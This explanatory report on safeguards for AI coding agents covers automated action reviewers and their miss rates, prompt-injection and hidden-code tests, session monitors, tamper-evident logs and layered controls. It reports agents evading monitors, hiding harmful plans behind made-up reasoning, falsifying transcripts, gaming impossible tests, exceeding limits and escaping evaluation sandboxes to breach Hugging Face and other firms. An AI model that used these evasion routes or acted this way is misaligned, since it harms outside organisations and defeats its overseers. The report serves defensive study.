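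To measure how often Auto-review obstructs ordinary work, OpenAI used real requests that its employees had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials, since users also approve dangerous requests.

These figures don't show which company's reviewer is better, because Anthropic tested its reviewer on real overeager actions and OpenAI used synthetic ones. OpenAI's recall also covers only actions that reach the reviewer, so it excludes any harm done inside the sandbox.

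### What the rates mean for a month of work

Suppose again that the retailer's agents make 10,000 tool calls in a month, 20 of them dangerous. If Anthropic's rates for real calls and overeager actions applied, auto mode would do the following:

dangerous calls blocked = 20 × 0.83 = 16.6

harmless calls blocked = 9,980 × 0.004 = 39.9

share of blocks that are right = 16.6 ÷ (16.6 + 39.9) ≈ 29%

So auto mode would stop about 17 dangerous calls, let about three run and block about 40 harmless ones. The first stage alone would catch about two more dangerous calls but block about 848 harmless ones, and only about 2% of the calls it blocked would be dangerous. Anthropic accepts the extra misses to avoid blocking so many harmless calls.

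The 29% also depends on how common dangerous calls are. If only two calls in 10,000 were dangerous, about 4% of the same reviewer's blocks would be correct. A high share of mistaken blocks therefore doesn't show that the reviewer is inaccurate or that a deployer can safely turn it off.

Mistaken blocks are usually less disruptive here than when a person has to deal with each one, because the agent can try another approach. They are still common in long tasks. At a rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block if the errors are independent, but they may cluster. If nobody has told the reviewer that the retailer's reporting server is trusted, it may block every attempt to send a report there, and three blocks in a row bring back the prompts. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the deployer's systems.

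### Vague requests and hidden code

Academic researchers have tested auto mode on harder cases and found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts about running servers and releasing software. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent should change, how far it could go or how risky the work was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

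The reviewing model's overall miss rate was high partly because 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which skip review. The model also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The overall miss rate was highest for cleanup tasks, at 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state, which had the same effect without a shell command.

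Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose deliberately ambiguous requests. Their figures show the risk of vague instructions and shouldn't be read as miss rates for everyday work. Anthropic's documentation from late November still exempts edits in the project folder, except those to a list of protected locations such as `.git`.

The text of a command also may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which programmers use to remove temporary build files. Each project defines what the command deletes, and in one project that might include the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell whether it does.

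The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an ordinary programming request can lead to harm.

| | No approval step | Auto mode | Caper inside Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from hidden code | 71.6% | 62.7% | 6.9% |
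| Safe twins blocked | – | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Harm on SABER | 19.7% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| SABER tasks completed safely | 57.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% |

The comparison between auto mode and no approval is weak. Wu and colleagues ran the reviewer on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, not on the model Anthropic uses, and the runs without approval used a different harness. Either difference could have affected both the harm and the number of tasks completed.

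The comparison with Caper, the researchers' own system, is cleaner because the harness, the agent's model and the reviewer's model stayed the same. Caper takes a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command there with no network access. It then gives the reviewer a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and the connections it tried to make. Caper keeps the result if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the snapshot. The large drop in harm from hidden code suggests that the reviewer's main problem in those tasks was missing evidence. This is supported by a further test, in which Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without the report and 1.0% with it.

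Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the hidden-code tasks, and they didn't test attackers who know how Caper works. A malicious tool could detect the trial run and do nothing harmful until later. Caper would also have limited use for the retailer's script, which works on a database on another machine. With the network off, the report would show an attempt to connect but not which rows the script would delete.

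Wu and colleagues didn't test Auto-review because most of the harms occur inside the workspace, where Codex's default settings wouldn't trigger a review.

### Tests with attackers

Anthropic's later evaluations pay more attention to attacks. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

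On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Misses fell from 12% to 7% across both sets, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to make its improvements, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the changes work more generally. Anthropic didn't report whether false positives rose, so the new version may have caught more attacks partly by blocking more actions of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

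Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But even with permission checks bypassed and no other safeguards, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced 720. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, so the test shows how well the models resisted these attacks but provides very little evidence about the reviewer.

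OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable in the same test. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. But Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the reviewer. Trajectory supplied its own browser connection, which left out safeguards in the companies' browser products. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

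The finding that none of the 720 attempts succeeded is also less certain than that number suggests, because the attempts repeat the same 72 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, about 4% of similar scenarios could work and the test might still find none. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode on 26 August 2026 that worked in three or four of five runs.

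OpenAI says that Auto-review isn't meant to protect against an agent that hides its intentions, since such an agent could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic argues that its reviewer could still catch an agent that conceals its reasoning, as long as the resulting action breaks a rule.

### Safety and output in everyday use

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is closer to ordinary work. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm, rated 7 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It says the gap appeared at every level it examined.

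Besides lacking random assignment, the sample contains only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The figures therefore can't show which mode causes less harm overall. For example, if the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would mean about six harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and about seven with auto mode.

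The evidence about Codex is similar but weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux said in a statement, quoted in another post by Willison (2026), that this happened most often in Full Access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. In those cases, the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. The statement gives no rates, and people who use Full Access may also give their agents riskier work.

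Both companies say automated review lets agents work for longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure confirms that there are fewer prompts, but it doesn't measure finished work. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It doesn't say whether these users were already more productive before they switched, or how many of the extra changes were good.

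According to Vorwerck's interviews, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block. Gusto takes this as a sign that the reviewer is useful, but the count doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

These customers, whom Anthropic chose to feature, still keep some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and an engineering manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A Gusto engineer checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

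Anthropic gave similar advice in March, when it described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully reviewed every action. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. How much safety a deployer gains therefore depends on what its staff did before. If the retailer's employees used to approve everything, a reviewer that catches most dangerous calls is a clear improvement, but it shouldn't replace a careful check before a change to the live customer database.

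### Changes up to December 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for several plans in August, then announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The reviewer has also changed since March, so the March error rates describe an older version with different rules. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then, and by late November its default model was Sonnet 5. For many sessions, Anthropic's servers now carry out the review as part of the agent's own model requests. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. The list of blocked actions now also includes weakening a security test and approving the agent's own pull request. Some attempts to send data outside are now blocked even if the user asks for them,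 so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Some decisions have moved back to people. By default, Claude Code no longer sends a command to the reviewer if it recognises that the command would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, it instead shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers.

Unattended runs have changed in the other direction. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. The November documentation says Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This makes one wrong block less likely to ruin an overnight job, but it also gives an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions more chances to find one that the reviewer misses.

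OpenAI has published less about how its reviewer has changed. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* that a Codex update on 5 August introduced safer default settings for Auto-review when the agent runs on a model with strong hacking abilities.

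## Monitoring whole sessions and keeping logs

Most of the controls described so far check one action at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose the retailer's agent needs realistic data to test the repaired report script. It queries the customer table, which its account may read, and saves 500 rows as a test file in the project folder, where it may write. It then pushes its work to the shared repository, as the employee asked. An outside contractor can read that repository, so 500 customers' details have left the company.

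Each step looks like ordinary programming. Claude Code's automated reviewer would receive the earlier tool calls, but the edit that saves the test file skips review because the file is inside the project, and pushing finished code is routine. Ordinary actions can also become harmful through repetition. Looking up one customer's record is normal support work, but ten thousand lookups copy the database.

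OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that developers of long-running agents have to ask where a sequence of actions is heading, as well as whether each action is allowed. A session monitor is meant to assess the whole sequence.

### How a session monitor works

The monitor is often another language model. It reads the agent's tool calls and their results, and sometimes the agent's messages and reasoning. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists several such research monitors, which score each step or the whole session.

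*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes an experiment in which monitors read complete records of office tasks and rated the agent's behaviour from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certainly harmful or misaligned). Their instructions were to treat going beyond the user's request as suspicious, even if no harm followed, but not to treat wide exploration of accessible information as suspicious in itself. Without such guidance, a monitor might flag every agent that reads many files, even though many ordinary repairs involve doing so.

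On this scale, a monitor might rate the retailer's session 1 after the query, 3 after the agent saves the customer details and 8 after the push. If the retailer set the alert threshold at 7, the alert would come after the agent had pushed the data. A threshold of 3 would trigger the alert before the push, but it would also flag many sessions in which an agent saves test data and later deletes it. The monitor's input also needs to include the fact that a contractor can read the repository, or the monitor may not flag the push.

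Rereading the whole session after every action takes a lot of computation. In a session of *n* actions, the monitor would read *n*(*n* + 1)/2 actions in total, or 20,100 for a session of 200, unless it could reuse earlier work. Some designs therefore use a check that needs little computation to decide when to look closely. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) simulates a security team's agents receiving a phishing email with hidden instructions to add its sender to a list of trusted addresses. A filter skips the routine work and selects the change to the list. A language model then traces the change back to the email and blocks the change. The filter may, however, skip a step that matters only in combination with others, such as saving the test file.

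OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors agents in several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or part of a word. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence. A deployer that uses the model only through the developer's servers could not run the first stage, because it cannot see the model's internal activity.

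### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal an aim that the actions alone would not. If the retailer's agent wrote that it was saving customer records for a test, a monitor could check whether it used them for that purpose.

The agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In half of the 50 sessions used in the office experiment, the agent planned a harmful side task in a hidden scratchpad and displayed made-up innocent reasoning. Reading the reasoning also exposes a monitor to the agent's arguments, which Anthropic keeps from its automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the written reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding was based largely on tests that pushed the model to evade monitors.

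### Who responds to an alert

In the system OpenAI described in July 2026, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who inspects the work and decides whether to resume it. Like an approval prompt, this relies on the judgement of the user, who may be in a hurry or may be misusing the agent. Users may take a pause more seriously because it is rarer than a prompt, but OpenAI does not report how often they resumed sessions they should have stopped.

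The August system, which OpenAI built for its own training and testing, pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agent may keep working while they investigate. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern, so even if both targets are met, a harmful run could continue for about an hour after the concern surfaces. An agent making one tool call every ten seconds would make 360 calls in that time.

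An alert also has no effect if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A security monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach.

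### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's July account is a rare description of a developer adding a session monitor after problems in real use. The company had tested a model trained to work alone for very long periods, then given some employees access to it. During this limited use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests, including some that went beyond the limits set for it.

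OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better. It then added the session monitor and gave users a clearer view of what the agent had done.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no successful serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

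OpenAI's account supports the claim that monitoring whole sessions can catch things that earlier controls missed, but it doesn't show how well the monitor works. OpenAI publishes no catch rate or false-alarm rate and doesn't say how many cases it replayed. The company also already knew about these cases when it built the safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar failures. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat the same behaviour in a replay.

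OpenAI assigned the severity ratings itself, and they may partly reflect luck. In one of the misses rated low, the agent issued a command that could have stopped many running programs, but the command timed out before taking effect. False alarms must have been a problem too, since OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and the company has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since then.

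If OpenAI publishes error rates, readers will need to know whether they are per session or per action, because a 1% false-alarm rate per action would interrupt far more sessions than a 1% rate per session.

### What a useful log records

A monitor can examine a session without storing it, but an investigator who arrives a month later needs a log. The entry for the query that fetched the retailer's customer records might look like this:

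| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Report agent, version 12, working for employee 381 | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Authority | Token 7F2, read access to customer data until 02:15 | Which permission covered the action |
| Request | "Fix the nightly sales report" | Whether the action served the task |
| Action | Full text of the query, sent to the live database at 02:10 | Exactly what the agent tried to do |
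| Result | 500 rows returned | What happened |
| Reviewer's decision | Allowed by the automated reviewer under policy 4 | Who or what approved it, and by which rules |

Each log entry also needs an identifier that the database and other services record, so that an investigator can match their logs to the agent's.

Logs can easily leave out the details of an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft's minimum log fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent sent an email without showing whether it went to a colleague or a journalist.

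Records of approval can be just as incomplete. Zhao invents a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to first approve a grant on the authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The mail server records the delivery, but the authorisation server has no matching grant. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. The click shows only that the chat window recorded a confirmation under a user's account. Even a proper grant would not show what the person understood when approving it.

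### Making tampering evident

Someone who wants to hide an action may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes this detectable by linking every entry to the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, calculates a digest for each entry, much as Jing's policy gate does for each approved script:

digest of entry *n* = SHA-256(digest of entry *n* − 1, sequence number, contents of entry *n*)

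SHA-256 is a standard function whose output, called a digest, changes completely if any part of its input changes. If someone edits entry 40, its digest no longer matches the one stored with it. Recalculating that digest breaks the link to entry 41, so they would have to recalculate every later digest in the log as well.

An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain. The operator can guard against this by regularly copying the latest digest somewhere the administrator cannot alter it, since a rewritten chain would not match the copy.

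The log may also contain personal data that the retailer must eventually erase. *aiAuthZ* calculates its chain from digests of the sensitive contents, so an operator can delete the contents and still verify the chain. The log would still show that a query ran and who approved it, but not the customers' details.

### What a log cannot show

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log entry, but it cannot show that the entry was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by making a programming agent's harness falsify its own records. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

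Records can be wrong without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects some model replies, such as those containing several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This left tool calls out of the records in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

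Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. The researchers made one subtle change to each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people whether the altered and original versions had been tampered with. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% and 42%. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

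A second record, written outside the harness, worked much better. It contained everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing the two records, under rules fixed before the runs began, exposed 64 of 66 alterations in runs with GPT-5.5. The check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

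The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and a single operator ran them all. An attacking model that knew the rules got false entries past the first version of the check by reusing genuine sentences, until the researchers changed it. An operator who controls both records could still falsify both. The model's provider may hold its own copy of every exchange, which can help detect this. In the GPT-5.5 runs, all 708 of the provider's copies matched the second record exactly. The retailer could use such copies to check its own logs, but it would depend on the developer to retain the data and keep it confidential.

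Few deployers have anything like this. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The researchers used a language model to inspect the code. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other.

Zhao gives a short proof of the underlying problem. If two possible histories would leave identical records, but the firm approved every email in only one of them, nobody can tell from those records whether the firm's claim to have approved every email is true. One unapproved email would disprove the claim, but proving it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records, and the agent's own log cannot provide that.

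### Blocking before or detecting afterwards

Permission rules, approval prompts and automated reviewers can stop an action before it happens. Session monitors usually respond after at least some of the harm has occurred, and logs are useful only afterward.

| | Block the action | Pause the session | Investigate the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the agent | Each checked action waits | None until an alert | None |
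| How long harm can continue | It never starts, if the control catches it | Until someone or something pauses the agent | Until somebody looks |
| Main costs | Wrongly blocked work | Computing power, false alarms | Storage, investigators' time |
| Best suited to | Actions that nobody can undo | Harm that builds up over many steps | Tracing causes and repairing damage |

Some checks take far more time or computing power than others. A permission proxy like Uppala's adds almost no delay. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, although this varies substantially between workloads. A blocking control has to allow or stop an action quickly, often before the action's purpose is clear. A monitor can wait for more evidence, but the agent may do more damage in the meantime.

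Waiting is acceptable mostly when someone can undo the action. If the agent makes a bad edit to the report script, the employee can restore the old version the next morning, so detecting the edit before the nightly job is enough. But the retailer cannot recall customer details once a contractor has copied them. OpenAI had a similar problem when its long-running model published a technique on a public site without permission. The company withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

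For actions that are hard to undo, the retailer should therefore block first and use monitoring as a backup. It should also judge a monitor by whether and how early it raises an alarm. StepShield, a benchmark mentioned in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, scores monitors on how early they detect harm.

### The 2024 visibility proposals

Researchers proposed many of these measures before agents were in wide use. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, published in January 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues described three ways for companies that run agents to show what the agents are doing. They called for more research into the feasibility and risks of these methods before anyone required them.

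The first was an agent identifier, such as a label on each request showing a bank that it is dealing with an agent. The label could link to a card listing the agent's permissions, test results and responsible parties, and the bank could refuse agents without a label.

The second was real-time monitoring, which Chan and colleagues thought would work best for violations of clear rules, such as spending limits. They also wanted monitors to compare agents, because some harms appear only across a group. For example, if many sellers' agents raise prices together, they may be colluding, though no single price change looks suspicious.

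The third was activity logs, with more detail for riskier uses. Chan and colleagues noted that some logs might have to outlast the agent, because harms such as biased hiring can take a long time to appear. They also warned that information about agents could in effect be information about their users, and recommended giving each investigator only the minimum information needed.

By the end of 2025, developers had adopted these ideas unevenly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. Only seven had stable, published technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from.

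Ten agents gave users a detailed record of their actions, and another six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four that ran autonomously had none.

Staufer and colleagues based their index on public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents themselves, so it may miss companies that monitor sessions or keep logs without saying so. The index also excludes agents that only write code.

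In September 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, including by customers, for misaligned behaviour. Under NIST's October principles, every agent should have its own traceable identity. Zhao reports that the IETF draft would require tamper-evident logs and that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft. Neither was finished in September, and any legal duty to keep logs is separate from both.

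## How much protection the layers give together

Every control described so far misses some dangerous actions. If the retailer uses several controls, the share of dangerous actions that gets past all of them depends on how often the controls miss the same ones. The risk that at least one dangerous action gets through also depends on how many chances the agent has to take one.

### Two imperfect layers

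Suppose an automated reviewer and a sandbox each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and the agent attempts 1,000 of them. The reviewer misses 100. If the two controls' misses are independent, the sandbox misses 10% of those 100, so 10 actions get past both, or 1% of the total. If the sandbox instead misses half of those 100, 50 actions get past both, or 5%.

share past both = share the reviewer misses × share of those that the sandbox also misses

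The combined miss rate of two controls can't be calculated from their separate miss rates alone. Two controls that each miss 10% of the actions they should catch could together miss anywhere from 0%, if they never miss the same action, to 10%, if they always do.

In Jing's tests, the policy checks let through 36 of 117 disguised commands, and the modelled sandbox missed nine of those 36, or a quarter. Tested alone on all 117 commands, the sandbox might have had a higher or lower miss rate, but a deployer who already has the policy checks needs to know its miss rate on the commands those checks let through.

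Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows how often the testers and the reviewer missed the same dangerous commands. Both missed 110 of the 1,053. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100, so the overlap was only slightly larger than chance would produce.

Protection also depends on how a deployer combines two controls. If either can block an action, fewer harmful actions get through but false alarms add up, so two controls that each wrongly block 1% of harmless actions together block about 2%. If an action is blocked only when both controls flag it, false alarms nearly disappear, but two independent controls that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss 19%. Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action only when both of its stages flag it, which is why adding the second stage raised the miss rate.

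### Repeated attempts

An agent that is refused usually tries something else. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past the controls and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 0.5% |
| 20 attempts | 9.5% |
| 200 attempts | 63% |
| Up to 200 attempts, if each failure has a 2% chance of getting the agent stopped | 20% |

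A control that stops 99.5% of dangerous actions does very well in a test of single actions, but an agent that keeps trying would probably get past it in a long session. To keep the chance of any dangerous action getting through in 200 attempts below 1%, the control could miss only about one attempt in 20,000.

The last row shows the benefit of reacting to failed attempts. An alarm that catches only one failed attempt in 50 cuts the risk by about two thirds, as long as a person or an automated system then stops the agent. A limit on blocked actions has a similar effect. In this example, auto mode's limit of 20 blocks per session would keep the risk to 9.5%, though the limit no longer ends unattended runs.

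Controls have more chances to stop an attack that needs several steps. If a control misses 10% of attempts, an attack with three dangerous steps has a 0.1% chance of succeeding when the agent gets one try at each step. With ten tries at each step, the chance is about 28%.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the agent or the defender. A fixed permission rule returns the same result for the same call every time, so an agent gains nothing by repeating the call, but a model's judgement of that call can vary. When Jing asked models to judge the same case repeatedly, at a setting meant to minimise randomness, the runs agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. An agent that learns from each refusal can also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

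### Lowering the chance of harm or limiting its size

A control can make harm less likely, or it can make the harm smaller when it happens.

expected harm = chance of harm × size of harm

Suppose the retailer has 100,000 customers and, without further controls, a 10% chance that an agent leaks the whole table. A reviewer that lowers the chance to 1% reduces the expected loss from 10,000 records to 1,000. A database limit of 500 records per task leaves the chance of a leak at 10% but reduces the expected loss to 50 records.

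The limit also holds if the retailer has badly underestimated the chance of a leak. But it has to apply to the whole task, because a limit of 500 records per query would let an agent copy all 100,000 records in 200 queries.

| Layer | Effect during the report repair | Chance or size |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The employee may refuse a command that clears last month's figures | Chance |
| Automated reviewer | It may block an upload to an unknown site | Chance |
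| Database account without customer tables | A hijacked agent has no customer details to leak through that account | Size |
| Sandbox | It blocks many routes out and confines file damage to the project | Both |
| Session monitor | It can stop an export after some records have left | Size |
| Log | It helps the retailer work out which customers to warn | Size |
| Backup | It restores figures that the agent deleted | Size |

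Size limits also fail if an administrator sets them wrongly. But they don't require anyone to recognise a dangerous action as it happens, so they can still work when the reviewer and the employee are both fooled.

### Why controls miss the same actions

Controls that rely on the same model can share its blind spots. If the retailer's reviewer and session monitor both run on the agent's model, an argument that misleads the agent may mislead them too. Using a different model should reduce this risk, but it won't help if both models lack the same fact, such as what `make clean` deletes in a particular project.

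Shared settings can be worse, because one administrator's mistake can make several layers fail at once. For example, an administrator might label the retailer's code repository as internal, forgetting that a contractor can read it. The permission rule would then allow the agent to upload customer details there, the reviewer would treat the repository as trusted, and the monitor would give the upload a low score.

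Heavy use can also weaken several controls at the same time. In Jing's tests, the log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. A log with this fault would be least complete when many agents were working at once, which is also when an investigator would find it hardest to reconstruct events from memory.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, the boundary meant to keep OpenAI's test agents off the internet failed. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and reached limited internal data and four private code repositories.

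OpenAI's technical report describes a case of correlated failure. Many test environments used the same internal service, with the same credential, to download software. The agents used this service both to reach the internet and as a message board. Network isolation, access control and the separation between agents therefore all depended on one service.

OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, although it had earlier warnings. After the alert of 27 June, responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws they knew about, but OpenAI kept the shared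 route. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet through the same service.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

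The formula for repeated attempts understates the danger here because the agents shared what they learned. Once one agent found a way past a control, others could copy it. To give the group information, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. A per-session limit on failed attempts would not have counted attempts across the group.

Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, but the researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

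### Evaluations with an open door

The other large group of incidents involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers. Some of its test environments had internet access that the developers did not know about.

In Anthropic's case, there was no network boundary, and Claude models gained access to the production systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this happened in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the access.

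Anthropic's false belief that the environments were closed weakened several layers at once. Anthropic therefore had no reason to watch for real targets, and its prompt told the models that they had no internet access. The models then mistook real systems for part of the exercise, so their own restraint failed too. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 talked itself out of a correct suspicion. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the system it had entered was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from three uncontrolled cases.

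Meta was missing the same boundary, and its Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems, according to a statement quoted in a 6 August post by Willison (2026). The post lists cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but none at Google. Semafor also reports that OpenAI models compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

These disclosures are not independent evidence about each company's controls. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later ones to a single scenario, in which the name of a fictional target company matched a real website. Developers that hire the same contractor can all be affected by the same mistake, just as several controls inside one company can.

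Irregular reports that these incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It says monitoring missed them because hacking tests are full of actions that look like attacks, and a monitor has to distinguish attacks on real targets from attacks on simulated ones. Detection should be easier in the retailer's sessions, where any attempt to break into another company would stand out.

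According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, but found no sandbox escape and no resulting harm. The result shows how far the agents went when no technical control kept them within the limits of their task.

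### From tests to ordinary products

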